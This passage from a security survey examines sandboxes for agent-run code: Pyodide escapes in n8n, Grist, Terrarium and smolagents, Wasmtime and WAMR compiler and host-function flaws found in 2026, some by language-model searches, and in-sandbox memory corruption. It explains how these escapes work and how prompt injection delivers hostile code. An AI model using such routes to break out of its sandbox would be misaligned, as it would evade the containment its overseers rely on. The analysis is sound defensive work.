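| langchain-sandbox | Deno | Deno's permissions | None | Archived the project |
| stlite | Electron, optionally Node.js | Electron's own sandbox, by default | None | No code change |
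| cibuildwheel | Node.js | Whatever limits the build job has | None | No code change |

Tokarev and Pearl state that all seven products used a list of forbidden Python features. Their case studies support this for n8n and Grist, and roughly for Terrarium, but describe no such list for stlite or cibuildwheel. Python code in all seven could clearly still use ctypes, a standard module for calling compiled C functions, and the functions it could call included Emscripten's more powerful ones.

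After the first two discoveries, the researchers looked for products with the same features, so the seven are not a random sample. They also found other repositories that they did not test. The study therefore can't establish what share of Pyodide's users is exposed. The evidence for the flaws themselves is good, since the developers of n8n and Grist published their own advisories and changed their products.

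### Why forbidding Python features was not enough

In all of these escapes, the interpreter only called functions that the JavaScript layer had supplied, without breaking WebAssembly's memory rules. The products' developers had meant to give the Python code no power over the host, but the interpreter could do whatever its imported functions could, including running commands or arbitrary JavaScript.

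The developers had put their restrictions one layer too high. For example, n8n replaced Python's function for running a shell command with one that only raises an error. But the original is a thin wrapper around a C function, and n8n left that C function in place. Python also lets a program inspect its own objects in detail, so code can often recover a function that a product has only hidden.

A list of forbidden features has to cover every route to every dangerous function, including any opened by new versions of Python and Pyodide or by the modules an application loads. Tokarev and Itach (2026) argue in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)* that such a list gets weaker over time by default. An allowlist of modules is better because it blocks anything its author has not thought of, but the code that enforces it still runs in the same interpreter as the code it restricts.

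Tokarev and Pearl also recommend building Pyodide without the functions that run JavaScript or start commands. This is the most direct fix, but it would not be enough on its own, because Pyodide has a separate bridge that lets Python use JavaScript objects directly, and one of Terrarium's two flaws came through that bridge. Their third recommendation, to run Pyodide in a process or container with few permissions, is the only one that still helps if the other two fail.

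### n8n

Companies use n8n to automate work across their systems, such as copying a sales lead from a web form into a customer database. Some use it to carry out actions chosen by an AI agent. An n8n server therefore tends to hold passwords and access tokens for many services. Users can add a step written in Python, which n8n used to run in Pyodide on Node.js. Tokarev and Itach found two independent ways past the sandbox's list of forbidden features. Either one let anyone with permission to edit workflows run commands with n8n's own rights. Those rights included access to n8n's database, so an ordinary employee with that permission could have made herself an administrator and read the whole organisation's credentials.

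The researchers reported the flaw on 27 October 2025 and date the patch to 24 December. The developers fixed it by no longer relying on Pyodide. According to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, version 1.111.0 had introduced an optional separate runner for native Python, and version 2.0.0 made it the default.

People have escaped from the new runner too. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) describes an escape that n8n's developers had patched by May 2026, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) describes another from June. GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) describes a way around the checker that examines Python code before the runner accepts it, so n8n's developers have again had trouble recognising dangerous Python by inspecting it. But both escapes were less serious than the Pyodide flaw because the developers had moved the code away from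 n8n's secrets. The escapes gave the attacker only the runner's container, whereas the Pyodide flaw gave them the n8n process with all its credentials. OSV rates the severity of the first escape at 7.1 and the Pyodide flaw at 9.9, although the two scores use different versions of the scale.

### Grist

Grist is a spreadsheet whose formulas are written in Python, so opening someone else's document means running their code. NVD's *CVE-2026-24002 Detail* (2026) explains that a malicious document could start any process on the server if the operator had chosen Pyodide as the sandbox. Grist had long recommended a different sandbox, gVisor, which places an extra layer between a program and the operating system's kernel. Grist's own hosted service uses gVisor, as do many institutions that run Grist themselves.

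Grist's developers had doubts about Pyodide from the start. In notes that accompany the code, they put the word "sandbox" in quotation marks because Pyodide was written for browsers, "where the browser does sandboxing". They also wrote that they did not know how much of Node.js the formulas could reach. Yet in the setting that selects Pyodide, they presented it as one of several kinds of sandbox, so an operator who saw only the setting would have had no reason to doubt it.

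*Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026) dates the report to 30 December 2025 and the patch to 20 January 2026. From version 1.7.9, Grist runs Pyodide under Deno by default. An operator can still switch Deno off, which restores the old risk.

### Terrarium's two flaws

Cohere, a company that develops language models, made Terrarium to run Python written by users or models. *Terrarium* (2024), Cohere's description of the project, credits Pyodide with blocking network access, subprocesses and access to the host's files. Cohere put the whole service in a container as a second layer, in case of what it called a breakout, and did not guarantee the sandbox's integrity. The Pyodide sandbox did fail, which left the container to protect the host.

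Terrarium had two separate flaws in 2026, both with a severity of 9.3, and they are easy to confuse.

Jeremy Brown found CVE-2026-5752 in Terrarium, which gave Python code a small set of JavaScript objects that were supposed to be harmless. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that one was an ordinary JavaScript object, which inherits links to more powerful parts of the language. Python code could use those links to run commands as the container's administrator and to contact other services on the container's network.

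Cohere appears to have fixed this flaw in version 1.0.1, and the public CVE record, which lists that version as affected, seems to be wrong. The record's publisher last changed it on 23 April 2026, as shown in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* (2026). The next day, CERT/CC revised its own note to say that version 1.0.1 contains the patch and is the final release. Tokarev and Pearl, who worked on Terrarium independently, also write that version 1.0.1 fixed the flaw. The Hacker News had called a patch unlikely because nobody was maintaining the project any more.

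The other flaw, CVE-2026-61522, is the one in Cyera's study. It let Python reach Emscripten's functions through ctypes, without involving the JavaScript objects. Version 1.0.1 didn't fix it, and Cohere then archived the project, so every official release of Terrarium has the flaw. In its note, CERT/CC advises users to upgrade to version 1.0.1 or move to something else. Since August, only the second option has been sound, at least for anyone who runs untrusted code.

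### smolagents

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for building agents that act by writing Python. Pyodide was an optional way to run that Python, and most users never depended on it. A developer who announced the option on Hugging Face promised "no host access" but also described it as a first version with known limitations. In its documentation, *Python code executors*, Hugging Face described the isolation as strong and said that Deno received only the minimal permissions needed.

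By default, those permissions included the right to start other programs, which the library's developers had granted so that agents could run tools. Code that got from Python into Deno could therefore start any program. Such a program runs outside Deno and doesn't inherit its limits on files and networks, so this permission largely cancelled the protection those limits gave.

Hugging Face responded by removing the Pyodide option. Tokarev and Pearl date the removal to early 2026 in one place and to May in another. The later date must be right, because Roucher (2026) still advertised the option in *smolagents 1.25.0* on 14 May.

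Removing the Pyodide option doesn't necessarily make users safer. By default, the library runs the model's code locally, in an interpreter that restricts what Python can do and doesn't use WebAssembly. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes an escape from that interpreter that an attacker could trigger through prompt injection, and NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reports that the fix was incomplete. Switching from Pyodide to the default therefore replaces one set of Python restrictions with another. The library can also send code to a Docker container or a remote sandbox, and either would be a better replacement.

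### Node.js and Deno as hosts

Once code has left Pyodide, the JavaScript runtime determines what it can do next. Node.js gives programs access to files, processes and environment variables by default, and its developers do not regard this as a flaw. Under the Node.js threat model, quoted in NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet*, any code that Node.js runs, explicitly including WebAssembly, is trusted and "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". A developer who runs hostile Python in Pyodide on Node.js therefore needs a security boundary that the project has said it doesn't provide.

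Node.js has an optional permission model, which does nothing unless an operator turns it on. Willison (2026), in *JavaScript Sandboxing Research*, lists it among the approaches to running untrusted code. Tokarev and Pearl are therefore slightly unfair to sum up Node.js as having no permission model.

Deno, by contrast, doesn't let a program read files, use the network, see environment variables or start other programs until the operator grants each permission with a flag. These flags resemble WASI's grants, but they apply to the JavaScript program that hosts the guest, not to the guest. Python code that reaches the JavaScript layer can therefore use any permission granted for the product's own JavaScript.

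That difference explains most of the results. At Grist, the host needed few permissions, so after the move to Deno the same escape no longer let an attacker run commands in the standard configuration. Grist did let Deno read environment variables, where many operators keep passwords, so an attacker might still find some. In smolagents, the host had permission to start programs, so Deno's other restrictions gave little protection.

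langchain-sandbox is harder to explain. It was a separate package for applications built in the style of LangChain, a popular agent framework, and it let developers choose Deno's permissions. Tokarev and Pearl report that Python code could call Emscripten's function for running system commands, and that Deno's permission for starting programs did not govern the call, because it went through Emscripten's emulation of an operating system instead of Deno's own command interface. But that emulation is itself JavaScript running inside Deno. They don't explain how it could start a real program without meeting Deno's check somewhere further down. The maintainers archived the package after the report, and the finding has no CVE, so there is no vendor's advisory to settle the point. It is weaker evidence against Deno than it first appears.

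Deno's permissions protect the computer from a JavaScript program, but no choice of flags makes them protect one part of that program from another. mcp-run-python, which was not in Cyera's study, is an MCP server that lets agents run Python in Pyodide. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* (2026), the Python code could use Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript to take over the server. An attacker who controls an MCP server can feed the agent false results without opening a file. OSV's *GHSA-6fgp-m6q4-j3q5* (2026) reports that the product's Deno permissions were also too broad and let the code contact other services on the same machine.

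Deno is the better of the two hosts for a developer who has to run Pyodide on a server. The safest arrangement is to run Pyodide in its own Deno process, with no secrets and almost no permissions, and to keep the rest of the application in a separate process that exchanges only data with it.

### Whose job the isolation is

Two of the seven projects, stlite and cibuildwheel, did not accept that they had anything to fix, replying that isolation is the responsibility of whoever deploys the software. stlite packages apps written with Streamlit, a Python framework for dashboards, to run in a browser or as desktop programs. cibuildwheel builds and tests Python packages for many platforms, including Pyodide.

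They have a good case. Someone who installs a desktop program already trusts its author, and a native version could read the user's files without escaping a sandbox. stlite also runs Python in the sandbox of Electron, a framework for desktop programs, by default. A developer has to choose the Node.js worker, which exists so that an app can use real folders. cibuildwheel runs a package's own tests in Pyodide, and the same tests run as native code on other platforms. Running unreviewed tests in a job that has access to publishing keys is a serious problem with or without Pyodide.

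The argument fails for products meant to run untrusted code. n8n's list of forbidden features existed only to restrict the people who write workflows, and Cohere offered Terrarium specifically for untrusted code. Tokarev and Pearl reasonably argue that a library may leave isolation to its deployers if its documentation clearly says so, but that a product's makers who call its environment isolated must state what it protects against and what it depends on.

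Pyodide's own position is less clear. Chatham called it "zero-installation sandboxed Python" while pointing out that every device has a browser. In the same talk he said that Python needs access to all of JavaScript's functionality, which would be a strange aim for a package meant to confine Python. The two statements are consistent only if the browser is the sandbox. Ecosyste.ms's June 2026 index record of Pyodide's repository shows no security policy or threat model, though the maintainers may well have published one elsewhere. A short statement that Pyodide is not a sandbox when it runs on Node.js would probably have helped several of the seven products.

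### What changes in a browser

Pyodide lets Python code use JavaScript as a feature, so code that does this in a browser hasn't escaped from anything. JavaScript on a web page can't start programs, and it can read files from the disk only if the user provides them. According to Pyodide's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer using Node.js can connect a real folder to Pyodide's file system, but a page in a browser isn't allowed to load local files. The functions that gave attackers access to a server in Cyera's study give them access only to a web page in a browser, and browser makers have spent decades defending computers against hostile web pages.

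NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends that the server send the Python an agent's model writes to the user's browser, which runs it in Pyodide. If prompt injection has made the code malicious, the damage is limited to that user's browser session, because the server, which holds credentials and other customers' data, never executes the code. The server also needs less computing power.

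A browser session can still contain valuable data, however. jupyter-kit's *Security model*, written for a tool that runs notebooks in web pages, warns that code in Pyodide can send requests to the page's own site with the visitor's cookies attached, and can read whatever the site has stored in the browser. Suppose a company's chat assistant runs generated Python in the page where the user is logged in. A hostile script could request the user's account details as the page does, then send them elsewhere if the page's rules allow it. User-editable code is safe to embed in a public site only if the site keeps nothing valuable within the page's reach, although panel-live's *Security Model* describes it as safe because there is no server to attack.

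Developers can deal with this by serving the page that runs Pyodide from a separate web address with no login or cookies. jupyter-kit advises this, along with a content security policy, a list sent with the page that tells the browser which addresses the page's code may contact. *Security Considerations* for Thebe, a similar tool, also recommends pages with no access to users' credentials. These measures are effectively grants, and the browser enforces them below the level of both Python and JavaScript. They require a browser, so they don't help an agent that runs on a server.

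## Flaws found in WebAssembly runtimes in 2026

The Pyodide escapes used functions that the host had supplied and did not break WebAssembly's own memory rules. Some writers treat those rules as unbreakable. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system for financial agents in which a proof checker must approve each action before it runs. As a last defence, the system runs its tools in WebAssembly, which Rashie calls a "mathematically secure sandbox". Rashie claims that an attacker who got a malicious proof accepted would stay "permanently trapped" there.

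This is a fair description of the language's core rules, but the proofs about those rules don't cover the compiler that turns a guest into machine code. Rashie also says control-flow hijacking is "mathematically impossible" because guests cannot touch the call stack. In this kind of attack, an attacker takes over the order in which a program runs its instructions. The claim is wrong even for the language, since corrupted data can redirect an indirect call to another function with the same signature. In October 2026, Wasmtime's developers disclosed a flaw that let a guest jump to arbitrary places in machine code without touching the call stack.

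### Eleven flaws in three weeks

On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories, two of them critical. They had found 11 of the flaws themselves in a three-week search using language models. A user had come across the other, a minor one, in ordinary use. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the 12 advisories were three times the number published in all of 2025, and they doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

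The search used a harness, a program that directs several language-model agents. The agents searched Wasmtime's code for possible flaws, and the harness then tried to confirm each one by producing a working demonstration. This matters because a model can easily describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist. The developers focused on the two compilers and on the parts of the runtime written in "unsafe" Rust, where the language's usual memory checks don't fully apply.

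Finds slowed after the first week and stopped after the second. The 11 flaws were in these parts of Wasmtime:

| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, a newer compiler that users have to select | 4 | 9.0 |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | 9.0 |
| Passing strings between components | 3 | 6.9 |
| Other code | 2 | 5.6 |

One of the two critical flaws was in Winch, and the other was in Cranelift on ARM64, the processor type in recent Apple laptops and many cloud servers. Neither affected Cranelift on x86-64, the processor type made by Intel and AMD. Most production systems have used that combination, and the developers have examined it most closely.

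The string flaws are the most relevant to a host that connects tools by different authors. When the runtime copies a string from one component to another, it may have to convert the string to a different encoding. For UTF-16, which uses two-byte units, the runtime checked the string's length in units, rather than bytes, against the size of memory. A string near the end of a guest's memory could therefore pass the check even though part of it lay outside that memory.

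GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* explains that, in the second string flaw, the runtime wrote to whatever address the receiving component's allocation function returned, without validating it. A malicious component could therefore direct the write up to 4 GiB from the start of its memory. The third flaw let a guest crash the host with a misaligned address.

Wasmtime's developers had fuzzed this code, but only with valid strings. They acknowledge that fuzzing with invalid strings could conceivably have found all three flaws. An untrusted guest component may well send invalid strings. The flaws also strengthen the case for the plan to move string conversion from the runtime into the guest.

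### One address checked, another address used

The critical Cranelift flaw of April, CVE-2026-34971, broke the bounds check without removing it.

The comparison with the memory's size and the subsequent load should use the same address, but Cranelift could compile a certain pattern so that the two steps calculated the address differently. The pattern adds a base address to an index shifted left by a fixed number of bits. ARM64 can do the shift and addition as part of the load, which saves time, but only for certain shift amounts. Cranelift checked the amount incorrectly and sometimes used the combined instruction for shift amounts it didn't support.

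As an invented example, suppose the guest has 100 bytes of memory. The correct calculation wraps around to address 40, but the combined instruction does not wrap and gives 1,040. The check uses 40 and allows the access, but the processor then reads from 1,040. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a reprint of the project's advisory, a guest could use this flaw to read and write arbitrary memory in the host.

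The flaw occurred only on ARM64 and only with 64-bit memories, which Wasmtime allows by default, so a hostile guest could use one. The operator must also have switched off the protections against Spectre attacks, which Wasmtime turns on by default and which prevent Cranelift from generating the faulty pattern. An operator could do this by accident, because disabling the use of processor faults to catch bad accesses also disables the Spectre protections. RustSec's *Miscompiled guest heap access enables sandbox escape on aarch64 Cranelift* gives the flaw a severity of 9.0, which is reasonable for a host that meets these conditions, though most hosts probably never did.

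Researchers had formally verified the part of Cranelift where the mistake later appeared. Cranelift chooses machine instructions by applying rules, each of which replaces a pattern in the program with instructions that should have the same effect. The researchers had translated these rules into a mathematical model, proved properties of them and published the work at peer-reviewed conferences. Wasmtime 32.0.0, released about a year before the advisory, changed the rules and introduced the mistake, but nobody updated the model. After the April search, the developers updated the model and reran the verification, which flagged the same bug.

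The proof method worked, but it was checking an old version of the compiler. The Bytecode Alliance plans to move the verification into Wasmtime's repository, where it would run automatically on every change to the rules.

### Critical flaws in October and December

In October, Wasmtime's developers disclosed two more critical flaws in Cranelift, both rated 9.9. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) dates the advisories to 19 October and the fixed versions to 19 and 20 October.

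CVE-2026-115889 affects all processor types. Cranelift numbers each intermediate value in a function, and later compiler steps use that number to refer to the value. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), Cranelift stored these numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a very large or specially crafted function could need more values than would fit. In release builds, which people use in production, the number overflowed without an error and then referred to a different value. Cranelift could then produce wrong machine code, in ways that an attacker might control.

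CVE-2026-115893 affects only ARM64. WebAssembly's `br_table` instruction chooses one of many destinations by number, like a switch statement in C. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026) explains that with more than about 256,000 destinations, Cranelift gave one of the resulting branches the wrong target. A guest could then jump to arbitrary positions in the compiled code. Machine code has no validation of its own, so a jump into the middle of a sequence can skip the instructions that enforce the sandbox.

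A third critical flaw, rated 9.8, followed on 4 December. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) lists it as RUSTSEC-2026-0637 and attributes it to jump distances that could overflow at the extreme ends of their ranges. The brief entry includes a machine-written discussion of the consequences. It lists possible code execution or a crash, but does not specify which processors are affected or what a guest would need to do to trigger the flaw.

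| Flaw | Processors | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-115889 | All | Before 36.0.19; 37.0.0 to 42.x | 36.0.19, 43.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-115893 | ARM64 | Before 36.0.19; 37.0.0 to 48.0.6; 49.0.0 to 49.0.3 | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 |
| RUSTSEC-2026-0637 | Not specified | Before 36.0.24; 37.0.0 to 48.0.10; 49.0.0 to 50.0.3; 51.0.0 | 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4, 51.0.1 |

Wasmtime's maintainers reported no attacks using the October flaws, and the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed neither on 26 October. OffSeq's entry for the December flaw mentions no attacks either, but it dates from the day the flaw was published.

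All three flaws seem to involve a quantity that exceeded the space or range the compiler allowed for it. Ordinary agent tools are unlikely to contain a function with 256,000 branch destinations, so a host could probably refuse unusually large modules without rejecting many legitimate tools. The advisories don't list this as a workaround, however, and a size limit might not catch every crafted function.

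The flaws threaten some of the agent systems described earlier more than others, because an attacker must first get a vulnerable version of Wasmtime to compile a module the attacker has chosen. Wassette allows this whenever it loads a stranger's component. ToolPro allows it less directly, because it compiles programs written by a model that an attacker may have misled. In micropython-wasm, the module is always the same MicroPython interpreter, and the attacker supplies only Python text. A script can't add 256,000 branch destinations to that interpreter, so the attacker would have to find a flaw that the interpreter already triggers.

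Wassette is in the worst position because version 0.4.0 contains Wasmtime 38.0.4, which all three flaws affect. Wasmtime's developers no longer support the 38 line and have released no fix for it, so Wassette's developers would have to move to a newer line to fix the flaws. A hostile component could exploit either of the October flaws on an Apple laptop with an ARM64 processor.

### Faults in host functions and grant checks

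Even with a perfect compiler, a mistake in a host function can break the sandbox. WAMR, a small runtime for embedded devices, had a critical flaw of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, and Anthropic described it in its public vulnerability ledger as *ANT-2026-P7DSVPH6*.

The faulty function lets a guest wait for several events at once, such as two timers. The guest supplies a list of events and an address for the results, and the host writes one result per event. WAMR checked only that there was room for one result, however many events were on the list, so the host could write past the end of a block of its own memory. A valid 116-byte module triggered the error in every run. The fix checks the full size of both the list and the results, rather than the size of one entry.

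Anthropic's model and Ada Logics, the security firm that handled the disclosure, rated the flaw critical. The ledger shows no rating from WAMR's maintainers. Anthropic recorded the flaw on 24 March, Ada Logics sent it to the maintainers on 7 May, and a patch followed on 24 June. The fix took much longer than the fixes in Wasmtime's April release, but the people who found Wasmtime's flaws could also fix them.

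WAMR has also had a flaw in how it applied network permissions. An operator can give its command-line program a list of network addresses that a guest may use. Before version 2.4.1, released in 2025, if an entry had no subnet mask, which sets how many addresses the entry covers, WAMR let the guest use every address, even if the operator meant to permit only one server (CVE-2025-54126).

Wasmtime had two faults in its handling of read-only files in 2026. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package*, the permission check for opening a file did not cover the option to empty the file first, so a guest program with read-only access could delete the file's contents. The other fault involved hard links, which give a file a second name. A guest with write access to another folder could create a hard link there to a read-only file and overwrite the file through that link.

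The developers fixed the first fault in May. They fixed the second later, in version 46.0.1 and in updates to three older release lines, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-58494*. A hostile notes tool could have used faults like these to destroy notes that the user had let it read but not edit, without reaching any file it had not been given access to or breaking any memory rule.

Some WAMR users distribute programs as precompiled machine code, which skips WebAssembly's validation at load time. In February 2026, Hung reported a high-severity flaw found by fuzzing, then followed up four days later in the discussion *Security vulnerability in WAMR* (Hung, 2026). A developer replied that the report raised a good question about WAMR's security model for precompiled code. An agent's host can avoid this issue by requiring untrusted programs to arrive as WebAssembly and compiling them itself.

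### How the defences performed

Wasmtime has more safeguards than most software of its size, and the year's flaws show where each of them stopped working.

Wasmtime's developers did not fuzz it continuously on ARM64. They rely on OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source programs around the clock but has no ARM64 machines, and they ran only occasional ARM64 tests by hand. They don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have caught April's ARM64 flaws. It might well have missed October's, because fuzzers mostly generate small programs and only enormous ones triggered those flaws.

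The developers also want to use fuzzing to check that invalid programs trap as they should, which is harder. A fuzzer can test a valid program by comparing the results from two runtimes, but an invalid access has no correct result to compare, so the fuzzer has to determine that the program should have stopped at that point.

Formal verification was the most precise safeguard, but it covered only part of the compiler. The Bytecode Alliance lists Cranelift's code generator as formally verified, although the published proofs cover only the rules for choosing instructions. The numbering of values and the encoding of long jumps probably lie outside those rules. If so, verification with an up-to-date model would have caught April's flaw and missed the later three. Extending the proofs to the rest of the compiler would take much more work than keeping the existing ones up to date.

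Guard pages, the inaccessible regions around a guest's memory, work best against small mistakes. In January, Wasmtime's developers fixed a bug in which one floating-point instruction on x86-64 read eight bytes more than it needed. With the default settings, the extra read would at worst hit a guard page and cause a trap. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24116* quotes the advisory, which advises against removing guard pages and calls them "a key defense-in-depth measure". The April search found a second instruction with the same fault, which had gone unnoticed after the January fix.

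Larger addressing errors can land beyond the guard region. In 2023, Cranelift sometimes calculated a 35-bit address on x86-64 where the standard allows 33 bits, so a guest could reach far beyond the 6 GiB or so of protection around its memory. GitHub's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* suggests a guard region of 64 GiB as a workaround, though far fewer guests can then run at once. April's critical flaw in Winch let a guest reach memory before or after its own, with or without guard regions, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-34987*. Guard pages around the guest's data also do little against a wrong jump, because the guest may then be running instructions that can address any part of the host.

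In two weeks, the language-model search found 11 flaws that the other methods had missed, but it also missed some. The Hacker News points out that anyone on ARM64 who installed April's fixes still had CVE-2026-115893, and according to the listed version ranges, those releases also contained December's flaw. The search stopped finding flaws in April because that harness, with those models and prompts, had found all the ones it could detect. The developers plan to keep scanning continuously and will require a search of this kind before any new feature enters the top support tier.

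These safeguards help users only once the fixes arrive. Wasmtime supports every twelfth version for two years and other versions for two months, so by late October only the 36, 48, 49 and 50 lines got fixes. A host on the 36 line would have gone through 17 patch releases, from 36.0.7 in April to 36.0.24 in December, though not all of them fixed security flaws. Users who stayed on that line for stability waited until October for a fix to CVE-2026-115889, while version 43.0.0, released in the spring, didn't have the flaw.

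Copies of a runtime shipped in other software quickly fall behind. The stable release of Debian, a Linux distribution, ships Wasmtime 26.0.1. Debian's tracker listed 30 open security issues for that version on 26 October and later 33. Debian's *rust-wasmtime* lists 19 of the 33 as important. Debian's testing release has 36.0.20, which includes October's fixes but, judging by its version number, not December's.

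Language models have also made it riskier to announce a fix in advance. Wasmtime's developers used to announce a security release several days ahead so that operators could prepare. In *Should we rethink our disclosure policy?*, Schneidereit (2026) asked in May whether this still served users. Alex Crichton, another maintainer, replied that anyone who sees such a notice can run a language model and find the flaw more or less immediately. Schneidereit suggested giving advance notice to a private list of production users instead.

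The public notices before Wasmtime security releases were already getting shorter. *Upcoming security release for Wasmtime on 2026-01-26* (Fallin, 2026) gave five days' warning, and *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) gave one. A shorter notice gives attackers less time to act before the patch is available, but they can still study the patch once it is public, so an operator who takes a month to update is exposed either way.

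### A weak boundary or a well-searched one

By 4 December, Wasmtime had at least 26 security advisories for 2026, while GitLab lists 22 for 2021 to 2025 combined. GitLab's two lists contain 19 of the 26, Debian's *rust-wasmtime* adds at least three more, and the rest are the two critical flaws of October and two flaws from 4 December. The second December flaw, which was of low severity, let a guest stall its host by passing lists whose elements take up no space. The true total is probably a little higher, because other entries, such as one rated 3.8 that Wiz's *RUSTSEC-2026-0223* dates to 31 July, may not be duplicates of these.

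A sceptic could take the five critical flaws found in Wasmtime in 2026 as evidence that the sandbox boundary is weak. Wasmtime had these flaws even though its developers had tested it for years, written it in a memory-safe language and verified part of its compiler. The last three came after the most thorough search in the project's history. They were in the default compiler, and at least one of them affected every processor type.

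The count may also be high because people looked much harder. Without the language models, April's release would have contained one minor advisory instead of 12, and the other 11 flaws would still have been in the code. The count also includes many problems that fall well short of an escape, because Wasmtime treats a guest's ability to crash its host as a vulnerability. Three of April's 11 flaws could only crash the host. Both of April's critical flaws required settings that few people use. A runtime whose developers searched and published less would have a shorter list but might well be more dangerous, which makes WAMR's record hard to compare with Wasmtime's.

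The second reading explains the jump in numbers better. If the quality of the code had suddenly fallen, most of the flaws would be recent. But December's flaw affects every release line back to the first, and the Bytecode Alliance writes that the April search found long-standing flaws. Critical flaws also occur outside WebAssembly. In October, the same month as Wasmtime's advisories, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw in the boundary around virtual machines, which many people consider stronger than WebAssembly's.

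Searching the sandbox boundary thoroughly has not yet made it sound. The flaws were just as exploitable before anyone found them, and attackers can now rent much the same models that the developers used. If the search were nearly finished, critical flaws should be getting rarer while the developers keep looking as hard as before. December's critical flaw came less than seven weeks after October's. Until that gap grows, anyone who runs strangers' modules should assume that the runtime has another critical flaw and keep passwords and other users' data out of the process that runs those modules.

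## Attacks that succeed without leaving the sandbox

Some attacks would remain possible even with a flawless runtime, because they break none of the rules it enforces. The simplest of these attacks exploits a bug in the tool.

### Corruption inside a tool

According to the paper that introduced WebAssembly, a buggy program could still "make a mess of the data in its own memory". Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020), in *Everything Old is New Again*, investigated how much an attacker could do by corrupting that data. They studied how compilers for C, C++ and Rust arrange a program's data in linear memory, and compared this layout with that of native programs.

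A native C program has several defences against a buffer overflow. The compiler places a value called a canary next to the buffers on the stack, and the program stops if that value has changed when the function returns. The operating system makes constants read-only, leaves inaccessible gaps between regions of memory, and loads the program at random addresses. WebAssembly programs had none of these defences in 2020. Linear memory has no gaps or read-only parts, so an overflow could run from the stack into the heap, or into text the programmer had declared constant.

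Lehmann and colleagues built three working attacks. One used a known overflow in libpng, an image library. Canaries stop that overflow in a native build, but in a WebAssembly build a crafted image could insert the attacker's script into a web page. Another ran on Wasmtime, against a small program that added a fixed sentence to a fixed file. An overlong input overwrote both the sentence and the file's name, so the program wrote the attacker's text to a file the attacker had chosen. Lehmann and colleagues call this an arbitrary file write, but WASI still checks the path, so the attacker can choose only among files the host lets the program write.

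The researchers analysed 26 programs with 98,924 functions to estimate how often such attacks might be feasible. Nine of the programs came from deployed applications, including Adobe's PDF viewer, and the rest from a standard benchmark. A third of the functions kept data on the unprotected stack. An attacker who could overwrite a function pointer in memory might be able to redirect a call to 48.1% of the functions.

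WebAssembly's signature check at each such call is coarse, because C's pointers and ordinary integers both become 32-bit integers. In one C++ program, the largest group of functions that the check treated as interchangeable had 3,893 members. In an older version of the same program, a check that the LLVM compiler offers for native code left at most 95 in a group. An attacker would first need to find a memory bug to exploit this, and these figures don't measure how many of the 26 programs have one.

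### What a hostile document gains

Suppose an agent uses a PDF converter written in C. The converter can read one folder and write to another, but it has no network access. A malicious PDF exploits a bug and takes control of the converter. The attacker can now read every document in the first folder, overwrite files in the second, and return any text to the model. The converter still cannot read the user's private keys or send anything to the attacker's server.

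A native converter with the same bug would probably be harder to take over, but a successful attacker would get all the user's permissions. For an agent's user, the WebAssembly version is the better choice as long as its permissions are narrow.

The harm an attacker can do also depends on how long the converter runs. Wassette starts a fresh instance for every call, so the attacker loses control of the converter when the call returns, though altered files remain. If an application keeps one instance running for many documents, the first hostile PDF exposes all the later ones.

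Splitting the converter into two components reduces the damage further. One component parses the PDF and has no grants. The other opens the single document the user asked for, passes its bytes to the parser, and saves the result. An attacker who takes over the parser can then read only the document they wrote and falsify only its converted text. *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022) similarly argues that components protect against a compromised library.

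The component that saves the result must not trust the parser. If it accepts a file name from the parser, for example, the attacker can choose which file in the output folder to overwrite.

### What compilers changed after 2020

LLVM has since gained canaries for WebAssembly programs that use WASI. *Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (Michaud, Pipereau and colleagues, 2024) identified two weaknesses in them. Programs check each canary against a reference copy, but they stored that copy in linear memory, where an overflow might overwrite it too. The canary's value also came from the runtime's random number generator, so it could be predictable if the generator failed. Michaud and colleagues published a hardened version that addresses both. At the time, programs built for browsers or Node.js had no canaries.

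Even for WASI programs, the compiler doesn't add canaries by default, as whitequark, in *[lld][WebAssembly] `--stack-first` should be the default for wasm-ld*, pointed out when arguing for a different memory layout. In the old layout, constants came first, then the stack, then the heap. The stack grows towards lower addresses, so deep recursion could silently overwrite the constants. With the stack placed first, it would run below address 0 and the program would trap. Rust and Zig already used this layout, and LLVM's *lld 22.1.0 Release Notes* list it as the new default.

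The new layout doesn't stop buffer overflows, which run towards higher addresses. It may make some of them easier to exploit, because the constants now lie directly above the stack. The attack on the file name in Wasmtime requires this arrangement. Anyone who compiles a C tool with the new default therefore has more reason to turn on stack canaries.

A host that has only the compiled tool can still add some protection. *Defending Buffer Overflows in WebAssembly* (Feng, 2026) describes a program that inserts canaries into a compiled WebAssembly file and keeps the reference copy in a local variable, which a write to linear memory cannot change. The canaries stopped the one published attack Feng tested them against, but Feng did not measure how much they slow a program down.

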